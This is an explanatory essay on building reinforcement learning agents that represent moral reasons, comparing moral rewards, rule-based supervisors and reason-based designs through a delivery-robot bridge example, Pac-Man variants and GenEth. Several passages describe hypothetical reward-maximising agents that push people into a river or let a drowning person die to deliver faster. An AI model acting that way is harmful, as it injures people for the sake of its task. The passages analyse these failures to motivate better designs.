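# Building artificial agents that represent and weigh moral reasons in reinforcement learning

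## What moral reasons and reinforcement learning are

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to make decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers as feedback, and learns over many attempts to make their total as large as possible. Engineers use the method for robots, vehicles and other machines that must take a long series of steps toward a goal. These machines also encounter people, and what a machine ought to do can change when someone is in its way or in trouble.

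Machine ethics studies how machines should behave toward people. For most of its history, the field has relied on logic-based methods. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) write that it has recently turned to reinforcement learning and, in their view, largely stopped drawing on moral philosophy. Some researchers are now trying to bring the philosophy back by building agents that recognise moral reasons and use them to decide what to do. Understanding this work requires terms from both computer science and ethics.

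### States, actions and rewards

A delivery robot is the recurring example in this work. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) places it on a grid with land to the north and south and water in between, crossed by one narrow bridge. The robot starts somewhere on the northern shore and has to carry a package to a field on the southern shore as fast as it can. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, begins with an easier version with no people.

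The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has six parts: (S, A, P, R, μ, γ).

S is the set of states the environment can be in. When no people are present, the state is just the robot's position. A is the set of actions, here moving left, right, up or down. P gives the transition probabilities, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Without people, every move takes the robot to the intended field, so the probability is 1 for that field and 0 for all others. When people move around at random, many of the probabilities are between 0 and 1. R is the reward function, which assigns a number to each transition. Dargasz gives +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. μ gives the probability of starting in each state.

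"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action. The state must therefore include any information about the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if people in the water drown after a certain time, the state has to include how long each of them has left.

The last part, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. If r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second and so on, the discounted return is

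G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Dargasz suggests a γ close to 1, such as 0.99. Suppose the shortest route takes ten moves. The robot collects nine zeros and then a 1, which the discount shrinks to 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. Now put a person on the bridge. In the world of Baum and colleagues, a robot that enters a bridge field where someone is standing pushes that person into the water. It can avoid this by idling until the person has crossed. Say the wait costs four steps. The package arrives on the fourteenth step, and the return falls to 0.99¹³, about 0.878. (With γ set to 1, both trips would earn exactly 1, and the robot would have no incentive to hurry.)

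A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the average discounted return from that state onward if the agent follows the policy. If someone blocks the bridge on half of all trips and the robot always waits four steps when this happens, the value at the start is the average of the two returns, about 0.896. If the robot never waits, the value is 0.914. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. The agent usually has to find it by trial and error because it does not know the transition probabilities.

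Under the optimal policy for these numbers, the agent pushes people into the river. "Optimal" here means only that no other policy collects more reward. The person on the bridge affects the total reward only by causing a four-step delay, which lowers the total by 0.036 and so favours pushing. Knoks and Slavkovik call agents of this kind rational in the narrow sense that they are efficient at reaching whatever goal someone has specified. A designer could add a penalty for pushing, and many do. The first design decision is whether morality belongs in the reward, in a set of rules or somewhere else.

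### Facts that count for and against

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses T. M. Scanlon's phrase to describe a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. Such a reason need not motivate anyone. For example, the fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity is a reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That motivates her, but it is not a normative reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax.

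A moral reason is a fact that counts for or against an action and bears on what someone morally ought to do. Many facts about a situation are not moral reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who could donate to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying because they have no doctor is a reason to donate, but the fact that the doctors are 179 cm tall on average is not.

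The usual argument for treating reasons as facts rather than beliefs is that only what is actually the case can favour anything. On this view, if the robot's camera mistakes a log for a swimmer, the robot has no reason to attempt a rescue, though the attempt might be reasonable on the evidence. Judith Thomson illustrated an awkward consequence of the view with a light switch. Through a freak coincidence, flipping the switch in your home will badly burn your neighbour, and you could not possibly know this. Thomson thought that you still ought not to flip it. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, and some of them count only facts that the agent knows or is in a position to know. A robot builder will end up close to this second view whether or not it is correct, since a program can only compute with what its sensors pick up.

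Philosophers also disagree about what it means for a fact to favour an action. Some hold that nothing more basic explains favouring. Others try to explain it through what one ought to do, good deliberation, or the desires or values that an action serves. Dargasz finds this variety encouraging because it suggests that an agent can work with reasons before anyone has settled which moral theory is true. That seems right about the mechanism for handling reasons, but somebody still has to decide which facts the agent will treat as reasons, and people who hold different moral theories may decide differently.

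### The promised dinner and the drowning child

The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, but neither fact alone determines whether you may tell it. Philosophers call notions such as "a reason for" and "a reason against" contributory because they contribute to the final assessment of an action without settling it. "Obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden" are overall notions, which reflect everything relevant in the situation. Reasons also come in degrees, since one can favour an action more strongly than another does, but these overall notions do not. An action is either permissible or forbidden, and it is obligatory when it is the only permissible one.

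Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate the distinction with a stock example. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you come upon a drowning child. You cannot both save her and keep the promise. Overall, saving the child is obligatory and going to dinner is forbidden, but the promise is still a reason to go. This explains why you owe your friend an apology even though you were right to save the child. If the promise had lapsed, you would not owe one.

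The idea is much older than machine ethics. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) discussed breaking a promise to meet a friend in order to help the victims of an accident. He called the contributory notion a "prima facie duty", but apologised for the term because it suggests a mere appearance of duty, and he meant an objective feature of the situation. Someone who rightly breaks the promise, he wrote, feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and has a duty to make it up to the friend somehow. He compared prima facie duties to gravitational forces. Each nearby mass gives a body a tendency to move one way, but its actual movement depends on all the forces together.

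Ross was arguing against G. E. Moore, who held that the right action is whichever produces the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that doing something else for someone you have promised nothing would produce 1,001. Ross did not think the extra unit could make it your duty to break your promise. Owing an apology for a broken promise does not by itself settle the dispute, because Moore's side can answer that apologising does some good too. One can also talk of reasons without agreeing with Ross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* points out that even a crude utilitarian, for whom only total pleasure counts, can say that Jenny's reason to take Jack to a party outweighs her reason to take Joe, because Jack would enjoy it more.

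In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) ask how several reasons yield one verdict. In their example, which is similar to the dinner case, you are on your way to lunch with Emma when you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. They observe that the two main formal theories of deliberation and justification, standard logic and decision theory, do not use the ordinary concept of a reason. Reinforcement learning does not use it either, because its agents maximise expected return, which is closely related to the expected utility by which decision theory ranks actions. Builders of moral agents therefore have to add the concept themselves, and they have mostly done so by ranking reasons by priority or by giving each one a numerical weight.

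An overall moral obligation takes into account all the moral reasons but not self-interest. An action can be right in terms of self-interest but morally wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a further verdict that takes both into account. For the delivery robot, the reward for the package stands in for self-interest. This is a simplification, since a customer waiting for medicine surely has a moral claim on the courier, but it keeps the task separate from the moral reasons.

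### The bridge in four constellations

When there are people on the map, two facts are morally relevant. B is the fact that a person is on the bridge, and D is the fact that a person is drowning. People fall off the bridge at random or when the robot runs into them, and they drown after a while unless someone helps. The robot can idle, and it can pull a person out of an adjacent water field. B is a reason that supports φ_C, the duty not to push anyone off the bridge. D is a reason that supports φ_R, the duty to rescue the drowning person. Baum and colleagues first described the duty supported by B as waiting in front of the bridge. Dargasz's version forbids only pushing, so the robot can do something useful while someone is on the bridge.

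| Constellation | Facts | Duties in play | What the robot morally ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the bridge or in the water | neither | none | nothing beyond its task |
| Person on the bridge | B | φ_C | let the person cross first |
| Person drowning | D | φ_R | leave the delivery and rescue |
| Person on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person | B and D | φ_C and φ_R | disputed |

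The conflict in the last row comes from the layout of the scene. If the robot can reach the drowning person from the northern shore, B and D both hold and it can respect both duties. It must set aside one duty only when its way to the water leads through the person on the bridge.

Baum and colleagues call this a moral dilemma in a weak sense, meaning that two moral requirements conflict but a right answer may still exist. Dargasz thinks putting the rescue first is defensible, but notes that intuitions shift with how likely the push is, how much harm it would do, and whether the rescue could succeed without it. Ross leaned the other way on a related question. He thought the duty not to injure others was more binding than the duty to help them, and that in general we may not kill one person to keep another alive. The bridge case is milder than his, because someone the robot pushes into the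 river is not yet dead and the robot might rescue both people. Still, a builder who sets the robot's answer takes a side in this disagreement.

### What "moral agent" means here

Papers in this field call such a robot an artificial moral agent, which would be a large claim if the term were meant in its classical philosophical sense. That sense usually implies that moral agents can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect them to keep to moral standards, and that they bear responsibility for what they do (Brey, 2014).

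Connecting moral reasons to reinforcement learning calls for only a minimal sense of "moral agent". In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue for a concept that requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. Anything that can perform actions for good or evil qualifies. An obvious objection is that this definition is far too broad, and they accept that animals and organisations may qualify. Knoks and Slavkovik treat the definition as a stipulation, which seems sensible. Calling a delivery robot a moral agent then means only that it can hurt or help people and that people can assess its actions as right or wrong. It does not imply that the robot is conscious, that anyone may blame it or that it has a legal status. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats legal status as a separate issue; the European Parliament considered one for robots in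 2016 as a way of handling civil liability.

### From facts to action

Combining moral reasons with reinforcement learning means building an agent that goes from facts to reasons, then to an overall obligation, and finally to action. The robot registers that D holds in the current state and treats D as a reason for a rescue. It combines this reason with any others present to reach an overall obligation, say φ_R. Then it has to turn φ_R into moves on the grid, with the package still undelivered.

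A chain like this also lets people inspect the reasons for an agent's action. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that if a purely reward-driven agent leaves its route, the only explanation is that it maximised the reward, which is uninformative. With the chain, the explanation is that someone was drowning. A utilitarian will say drowning counts as a reason because of its bad consequences, and a Kantian because of the person's dignity, but both can accept this explanation of the rescue.

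Each step can also fail independently. The robot may fail to detect the person in the water. It may detect the person but not treat that fact as a reason to act, or treat it as a reason but rank it below something trivial. Finally, it may identify the right obligation but not have learned how to reach the water's edge. All four failures look the same to an observer, because in each case the robot moves on and the person drowns, but the first calls for a better sensor, the second and third for corrections to the robot's reasons, and the fourth for more training.

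## Choosing where morality enters the agent: rewards, rules or reasons

A robot that earns reward only for deliveries will push people off the bridge, so its designer has to build morality in somewhere. The designer can change the reward, adding points for rescues and penalties for pushing, or write rules that remove forbidden moves before the robot chooses what to do. The designer can also give the robot reasons, meaning facts linked to duties, and have it derive its obligations from them.

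Dargasz argues that choosing between rewards, rules and reasons usually commits the designer to one side of a dispute in moral philosophy. Dargasz associates rewards with consequentialism, which judges an action only by its consequences, and rules with deontology, which judges an action by whether it conforms to certain duties. Dargasz associates reasons with neither theory and considers this a large advantage. Whether the argument works depends on the details of the three designs.

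### Moral reward and its weight

Dargasz's example of a moral reward for the bridge is −1 when the robot pushes someone into the water, +1 when it has rescued everyone, and 0 otherwise. The designer can add this to the +1 for a delivery, but a robot trained on this seemingly reasonable sum can leave people to drown.

Suppose the robot is one move from its goal when someone starts drowning five moves away, and that the delivery ends the trip. Take a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the differences easier to see than 0.99 does. Delivering at once earns 1. A rescue takes five moves and a pull, so its reward comes on the sixth step. The robot then needs five moves to get back and one more to reach the goal, so the delivery comes on the twelfth. If w is a multiplier on the moral reward, rescuing first earns

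w × 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.590w + 0.314.

The rescue route's return exceeds 1 only if w is above about 1.16. With w = 1 the route earns 0.904, so the optimal policy is to deliver the package and let the person drown.

The figure of 1.16 has no moral meaning. It falls to 0.11 if the discount factor is 0.99, and rises to about 2.55 if the factor is 0.9 and the person is ten moves away. A designer who picks a weight by looking at a few situations may choose one that is badly wrong for others.

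Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, replace the guess with a calculation. They start with a task reward, R₀, and a separate ethical reward with two parts, R_N and R_E. R_N is −1 whenever the agent breaks a norm by doing something prohibited or failing to do something obligatory. R_E is a number up to 1 for actions that deserve praise. They include praise because norms alone would miss good actions that go beyond duty, such as acts of charity. The value of a policy is then a vector with one total for each reward.

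A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as any policy can. An ethically optimal policy does best at the task among the ethical policies, so task performance matters only when choosing between policies that are equally good morally. The designer then combines the task reward R₀, the penalty for breaking norms R_N and the reward for praiseworthy actions R_E into a single reward, R₀ + w(R_N + R_E), which any standard learning algorithm can handle. The ethical weight is the value of w above which every policy that maximises this combined reward is ethically optimal.

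The test case is a small grid where garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw the garbage aside, which hurts another agent if that agent is standing there, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. A separate moral reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. The algorithm first collects every policy that is optimal for at least one positive weight. This set, known as the convex hull, contains three policies in this game.

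| Policy | Task value | Moral value | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Obeys the norm against hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The algorithm then compares the two policies with the highest moral values. Setting 0.59 + 0.24w equal to 1.43 + 0.12w gives w = 7, so any larger weight, such as 7.1, gives the more moral policy the higher total. In the resulting environment, an agent using Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm, settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 attempts.

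Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists in every finite environment where an ethical policy is possible. The proof applies to optimal policies, but trained agents often only approximate these. With a weight of 7.1, the bin policy has a value of 2.294 and the next-best policy 2.282, so a small learning error could lead the agent to rank them in the wrong order. A larger weight would widen the gap, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest weight that works because it changes the original task least.

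The condition that an ethical policy must be possible excludes moral dilemmas, since norms are assumed never to contradict each other. The justification for setting dilemmas aside comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that if a true dilemma offers good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would.

But suppose someone on the bridge blocks the robot's way to a drowning person who will stay afloat long enough for the robot to wait. Waiting and then rescuing looks clearly right, but pushing through brings the rescue forward, and discounting makes an earlier rescue earn more praise. No policy then avoids every violation and also earns the maximum praise, so by definition no ethical policy exists and the proof does not apply. Dargasz redefines an ethically optimal policy as one that maximises the sum of penalties and praise.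 This gives an answer in every case, but it also lets enough praise outweigh the penalty for a push.

### Ranking several values

A robot will usually have to respect several values, not only civility. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a ranked list of values. The extended method is guaranteed to produce an environment in which the agent learns to act in line with the whole list while pursuing its own objective, which counts as one more value, "achievement". In the paper's example, a self-driving car learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks safety, comfort and achievement.

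Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) had already proved a result of this kind in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. They rank policies by how well they do on the most important value and use each lower value only to break ties. In any finite environment, the rewards for the different values can be given positive weights and added together so that the top-ranked policy is optimal for the sum. Their algorithm computes the convex hull, sorts its policies by this ranking, and uses linear programming to find the smallest suitable weights.

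In the 2023 version of the car example, the values are ranked safety, then comfort, then achievement, yet achievement has the largest weight, at 1, compared with 0.75 for safety and 0.55 for comfort. Before weighting, the car gets 14 points for arriving and loses 10 for running into a pedestrian or driving over a bumpy area. After weighting, it loses at most 7.5 points for hitting a pedestrian, about half of what it gets for arriving. This penalty is enough on that map because the car gives up only 4 points of task value by avoiding every pedestrian and every bump. The weights do not measure how much a pedestrian matters, and a designer would have to recalculate them for another map.

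The calculation is also slow. It took just under five hours with seven values and almost a million states, and nearly always more than ten hours with more values.

Still, the theorem matters for comparing designs because it shows that rewards, as well as rules, can provide strict priorities. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats a suggestion by Peter Vamplew and colleagues that separate rewards may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward. For a strict ranking in a finite world, using a single reward is difficult but not impossible.

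### What a single number leaves out

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what a reward could stand for in moral terms. A reward cannot be a verdict such as "permissible", because rewards come in degrees. It might represent a reason for or against an action, or how good the action is in some respect. But each transition has only one reward, so it can represent only one reason or one respect. Going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy, and a single number cannot represent both facts. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it is not obvious that one can always add them up.

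Suppose the robot on the bridge pushes someone into the water on its way to a drowning person, then rescues them both. Without discounting, Dargasz's example reward totals −1 + 1 = 0, the same as for a trip on which nothing happened, although only the first trip gives someone grounds for complaint. A separate reward for each duty would distinguish the two trips, with totals of (−1, +1) and (0, 0). This helps whoever inspects the design more than it helps the agent in Rodriguez-Soto's method, because that agent trains on the weighted sum and never receives the separate rewards.

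Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three designs, beginning with a 2016 proposal by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman. In its "Cake or Death" example, an agent does not know whether the ethical act is baking a cake for three people or killing them. The reward is 1 for baking if that is ethical, and 3 for killing if that is ethical. The agent can also ask a companion which is ethical. If both possibilities are equally likely and the wrong choice brings no reward, baking has an expected reward of 0.5 and killing 1.5. Asking first raises the expected reward to 2 if asking carries no penalty, so the optimal policy is to ask, which Abel and colleagues consider sensible.

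Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the reward standing for morality alone, because this makes it clear what calling the agent's behaviour moral would mean. But the same reward makes killing three people the morally best action in one of the two states. If asking reduced the reward by more than 0.5, the optimal policy would even be to kill without asking. They also object that the agent's policy is moral only incidentally, since the agent selects it to maximise expected reward. This objection seems less convincing, because if the reward really did measure moral value, maximising expected reward would be reasonable when the agent is unsure what is right.

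Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) wanted an agent that plays the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although eating a frightened ghost normally earns 200 points. From demonstrations of such play, they inferred a reward function that gave eating ghosts a weight of about −0.97. They trained one policy on this reward function and another on the ordinary game score. A third component, the orchestrator, chooses which policy to follow at each moment. Depending on how the designer sets the balance between the two policies, Pac-Man either eats no ghosts or scores more points.

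Knoks and Slavkovik object that the inferred reward mixes game points with the intended moral penalty, which leaves no separate moral standard by which to call any of the behaviour moral. Even if the cautious setting keeps the ghosts safe, nobody can say which setting is right without such a standard. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues also worry about learning from demonstrations because observed behaviour reveals people's habits, which may not be ethical.

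The ranked values of the 2026 paper do best, because each value has its own reward, so there can be different moral reasons for an action. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the ranking never changes, although a child's welfare might matter more than a promise in one situation and less in another. The same objection applies to a reason-based robot that always puts rescue above not pushing. They also object that achievement is self-interest rather than a moral value, and the method only forbids ranking it first. An agent may therefore learn to sacrifice a moral value ranked below achievement to its own task. How bad this is depends on the value. A car that accepts a bumpy ride to arrive sooner is hardly immoral, but one that ranked honesty below achievement would be.

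### Rules that filter actions

Emery Neufeld and colleagues also worked with Pac-Man, but they did not change the reward. They added a "normative supervisor", which Dargasz takes as the main example of the rule-based approach. The supervisor uses deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its rules are defeasible, so a conclusion holds unless a conflicting rule defeats it. At each step the supervisor uses the facts of the current state to work out which actions the rules forbid and removes them, and the agent chooses from the rest.

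On the bridge, the supervisor would remove moves onto an occupied field from the agent's options. Nobody has to calculate a weight, and it makes no difference whether the delivery earns 1 or 1,000. Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which the player still collects food pellets but must not eat ghosts. A stated prohibition protects the ghosts, whereas in Noothigattu's version their protection depends on a penalty inferred from demonstrations and on the balance setting.

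Dargasz grants that rules give the designer direct control, including over which duty wins in a conflict. Baum and colleagues object that someone has to write the whole rule set beforehand. Dargasz adds that a supervisor of this kind enforces only duties not to do things, which are the only duties in vegan Pac-Man. But in a rescue, the robot has to find its way to the water, and removing bad moves does not by itself teach it the route.

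### Reasons and two kinds of justification

The case for reasons starts from how people handle moral uncertainty. Most people could not say which ethical theory is true, but they recognise a reason to help when they see someone in the water, and when reasons conflict, they can often say which matters more. Baum, Dargasz and their co-authors want an agent that does the same. It has default rules that link facts to duties, such as δ1 = B → φ_C and δ2 = D → φ_R, and a priority order for conflicts. It learns these from a moral judge (a person, group or program) that points out which duty the agent breached and why.

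Knoks and Slavkovik offer some support for the claim that this favours no particular theory. They report wide agreement among philosophers that reasons for and against, together with a few notions such as "required", are enough to describe the structure of most ethical theories.

Dargasz's agent is less neutral than the idea behind it. Its rules respond only to present facts, such as D, and its reasoning ignores the likely results of an action. A consequentialist judge who thought a hopeless rescue should not outrank a dangerous push would have no straightforward way to teach the agent this. Dargasz acknowledges the problem and says the framework should in principle leave the decision to the judge.

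The other argument concerns justification. Baum and colleagues do not try to settle the disputed case on the bridge, and require only actions that can be justified. An action is externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it overall. It is internally justified if the reasons that the agent has favour it overall. (They call actions of the external kind "justifiable" and those of the internal kind "justified", which is easy to mix up.)

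An action can be internally justified without being externally justified, and vice versa. Suppose the robot waits for someone to cross the bridge while another person drowns behind a pillar, out of its sensors' range. The person on the bridge is the only reason the robot has, so waiting is internally justified. If rescue takes priority, waiting is not externally justified, because someone is in fact drowning. Conversely, a robot with no rule about drowning might pull a swimmer out while trying actions at random. That rescue is externally justified but not internally justified, because the robot did not have the reasons that favour it.

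The architecture ensures only internal justification, meaning that the robot's actions are justified by the rules it has learned. A filter restricts the robot to actions that fit the obligations it has derived, and if it has learned no rules, it derives no obligations. Someone could also teach it bad rules, which it would follow just as strictly. Dargasz concedes that conclusively settling what counts as sound moral reasoning would require access to the moral truth, which the approach was supposed to do without. The soundness of the robot's moral reasoning therefore depends on the choice of judge.

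The remaining advantage is practical. If the robot ignores a drowning person, someone can look at its rules, see that δ2 is missing and add it. With a single summed reward, the same person would have to adjust a number and retrain the robot to find out whether the change was large enough.

### Do rewards imply consequentialism?

Dargasz objects that moral rewards attach numbers to outcomes, as a consequentialist would, but a reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the action a as well as on the resulting state s′. A designer can penalise the robot for pushing someone into the water and not penalise it when someone slips in, although the person ends up in the water either way. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues use norms that penalise an action in a given state whatever follows from it. They want their definition of a moral value to be compatible with duty ethics and virtue ethics too.

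The stronger ground for the charge is that the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. If pushing one person now is the only way to avoid pushing two people shortly afterwards, the optimal policy is to push now. Many deontologists would reject this, because they think the duty is not to push anyone, which is different from aiming to keep one's lifetime number of pushes low. Discounting makes matters stranger, since with a factor of 0.9 a push ten steps from now counts only about a third as much as a push now. Ranking "do not push" first does not help, because the robot then minimises the discounted number of pushes before it considers anything else.

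Some philosophers think any moral theory can be restated as an instruction to bring about the best consequences, given a suitable account of what is best. Dargasz notes that others deny this. If the restatement always works, training on rewards rules out no theory and the charge is harmless. If it sometimes fails, the designer can't use some theories, probably including those with strict duties of the kind just described. Rewards do commit a designer to maximising a total, but whether that amounts to consequentialism depends on this unresolved dispute.

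The corresponding claim about rules is even weaker. A utilitarian could accept the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them" because following it does more good than calculating the consequences each time. The form of a rule does not determine why anyone adopts it, which is a problem for the reason-based design because D → φ_R has the same form.

### Are ranked reasons different from ranked rules?

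Dargasz compares the two designs in a section called "The Supervisor and the Reasoner". Both filter actions, allow one rule to defeat another, and settle conflicts by an explicit order. If a designer gives them the same content (do not push if B, rescue if D, and rescue first in a conflict), they should reach the same verdict in all four constellations on the bridge, so any substantive difference between them must lie elsewhere.

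One possible difference between the reason-based agent and the supervisor is that the agent learns its rules from feedback, while the supervisor starts with a complete set. This difference concerns where the rules come from, and a supervisor's rules could in principle be learned from feedback too. In Dargasz's prototype, the judge is itself a program with fixed rules, so for now a rule set written in advance determines what the agent learns. Dargasz eventually intends to use human judges, which would change this.

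Dargasz emphasizes goals because the reason-based agent can carry out a rescue and the supervisor cannot. This is a real advantage, but it comes from a part of the agent trained separately to reach the water. In their original design, Baum and colleagues used only a filter and assumed that someone had already listed, for every state, the moves that begin a successful rescue. A rule-based agent could use the same list or the same trained part.

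In the filter that Baum and colleagues describe, a rule that loses has no further effect on what the robot does, because the permitted actions depend only on the rules that win. One might expect a defeated reason to still matter, as a broken promise still calls for an apology. Two weaker reasons also cannot together outweigh a stronger one, because a rule loses as soon as a single higher-ranked rule conflicts with it. An agent that weighed its reasons would differ more clearly from one that follows ranked rules.

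The remaining difference is modest and lies in the format. Every rule in a reason theory must include a fact that supports the duty, and so must every correction from the judge, as in "you should have rescued her, because she was drowning". Vegan Pac-Man's rule against eating ghosts includes no fact that counts against eating them. Rule-writers can include such facts, but a reason theory requires them to.

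## Encoding the morally relevant facts

The robot's rules refer to people on the bridge and people in the water, but a reinforcement learning agent receives only a state. In Dargasz's simulation, the robot receives the state as a list of coordinates for itself, the water fields and the people. The rule δ2 = D → φ_R can apply only after something has determined from those coordinates that someone is drowning.

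### Labels on states

Baum and colleagues do this with a labelled Markov decision process, as does Dargasz. It extends the standard model with a set of propositions, here B and D, and a labelling function l, where l(s) is the set of propositions true in state s. On the bridge map, the function only has to check whether anyone is on a bridge or water field.

| Constellation | l(s) | Rules that fire |
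|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the bridge or in the water | ∅ (the empty set) | none |
| Person on the bridge | {B} | δ1 |
| Person drowning | {D} | δ2 |
| Person on the bridge and another drowning | {B, D} | δ1 and δ2 |

A rule fires only if its premise is in l(s) or follows from the agent's other knowledge. If D is not in l(s) and cannot be inferred, δ2 does not fire, even when there are people in the water.

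The labels in the last row do not show whether the two duties conflict, since that depends on the layout of the scene. The agent has to check separately whether any available move fits both duties.

The labels also leave out how many people are in the water and how long each has left. The robot still uses the coordinates to find its way during a rescue. But apart from the check for conflicts, nothing the labels omit affects which duties the robot has.

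### Which facts, and how finely to cut them

The designer chooses the propositions before training, and feedback can't add to them later. Each correction from the moral judge must cite a fact in l(s), so the judge can teach the robot to respond only to facts that have labels. If dogs also fell into the river and no label covered them, no amount of feedback would produce a working rule about dogs. The designer can leave the rules to be learned from feedback, but still has to list all the morally relevant facts in advance.

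There is little guidance on which morally relevant facts to encode. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed existing systems and found that their "ethical features" varied widely. One care robot's features included both "readiness", which is mostly battery charge, and "good". ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft, had separate features for collisions with people and collisions with aircraft, though both concern safety. Dennis and Fisher concluded that the field did not yet understand what makes a suitable feature, or whether features form a hierarchy.

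How finely the labels should distinguish between situations is also a moral question. D is true both when someone slips off the bridge and when the robot pushes someone off. Ross thought that making up for one's own wrongful acts was a separate duty from helping others, and a judge who agreed might want the robot to rescue its own victim first. The robot would then need a second label, "a person I pushed is in the water". It would also need a richer state, because l(s) depends only on the current state, and how a person got into the water can't be inferred from their position.

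Dargasz considers a similar split between drowning people and drowning animals. If both share one label, the robot has an equally strong duty to each. Giving each its own label and rule lets a judge teach the robot to save people first, but what it learns about one label does not carry over to the other, so someone has to teach it about animals separately. Each added true-or-false fact also doubles the number of possible label sets, so ten facts allow 1,024.

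### General knowledge and facts that only change a reason

Background knowledge can restore some of this lost generality. Dargasz gives the agent statements that are true in every state, such as "if someone is drowning, someone is in need". A rule that links need to a duty to help then applies whenever someone is drowning, even though the labelling function never outputs "in need". The earlier design by Baum and colleagues had no such statements.

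Unlike default rules, these statements have no exceptions, so a wrong one causes errors wherever it applies. "If someone is in the water, someone is in need" is safe on the bridge map, where nobody can get out of the river unaided. At a beach, it would make the robot pull out swimmers who don't need help.

Some facts matter morally without counting for or against any action. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) gives the example of deciding whether to give your hungry niece a piece of cake. She stole a toy earlier, which is a reason against giving her the cake. Her sincere regret weakens that reason but is not itself a reason to give her the cake. In the bridge case, the fact that the person in the water is wearing a life jacket could work the same way.

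A rule of the form X → φ cannot represent a fact that only weakens a duty, such as a drowning person wearing a life jacket, because X has to support the duty. The designer could change the label to "a person without a life jacket is drowning", but the robot would then have no duty to someone who is wearing one. Representing a weaker duty requires numerical weights, which modifiers such as regret can raise or lower.

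### How GenEth describes a case

In the bridge example, the programmer writes the list of facts. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program of the same name that builds the list with ethicists, one case at a time. The ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, states which is better, and names the ethically relevant features. An integer records how far each action involves each feature, and each feature comes with a duty to maximise or minimise it.

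One of their domains is a car that can take control from its driver. The five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Each list in the table shows how much an action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) each duty, in the order given here.

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action |
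|---|---|---|---|
| Driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | leave the driver in control |
| Driver is far over the limit with no apparent excuse | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | take control |

GenEth subtracts the worse action's values from the better action's. For the hospital case this gives (0, 0, 2, −2, 2), meaning that leaving the driver in control is better by two for autonomy and for preventing harm, and worse by two for speed. The program uses such differences to derive a general principle for comparing actions.

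The label "the driver is speeding" cannot by itself separate these two cases, although they need opposite verdicts. GenEth is built to detect this problem. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are right, then either a feature is missing or the range of degrees is too narrow, and the ethicist has to add the feature or widen the range. In the driving example, the hospital case led to adding features for speed and harm. A later case, with a hay bale ahead and another vehicle close behind, led to widening two of the ranges from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2].

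Anderson and his co-author tested the resulting principles on five ethicists, who each answered 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. But 60% of the questions came from training cases and one of the ethicists worked on the project, which weakens the result. Without that ethicist, who agreed every time, agreement falls to 85%. The questions also described each situation in words, so the test did not show whether a machine could pick out the morally relevant features for itself.

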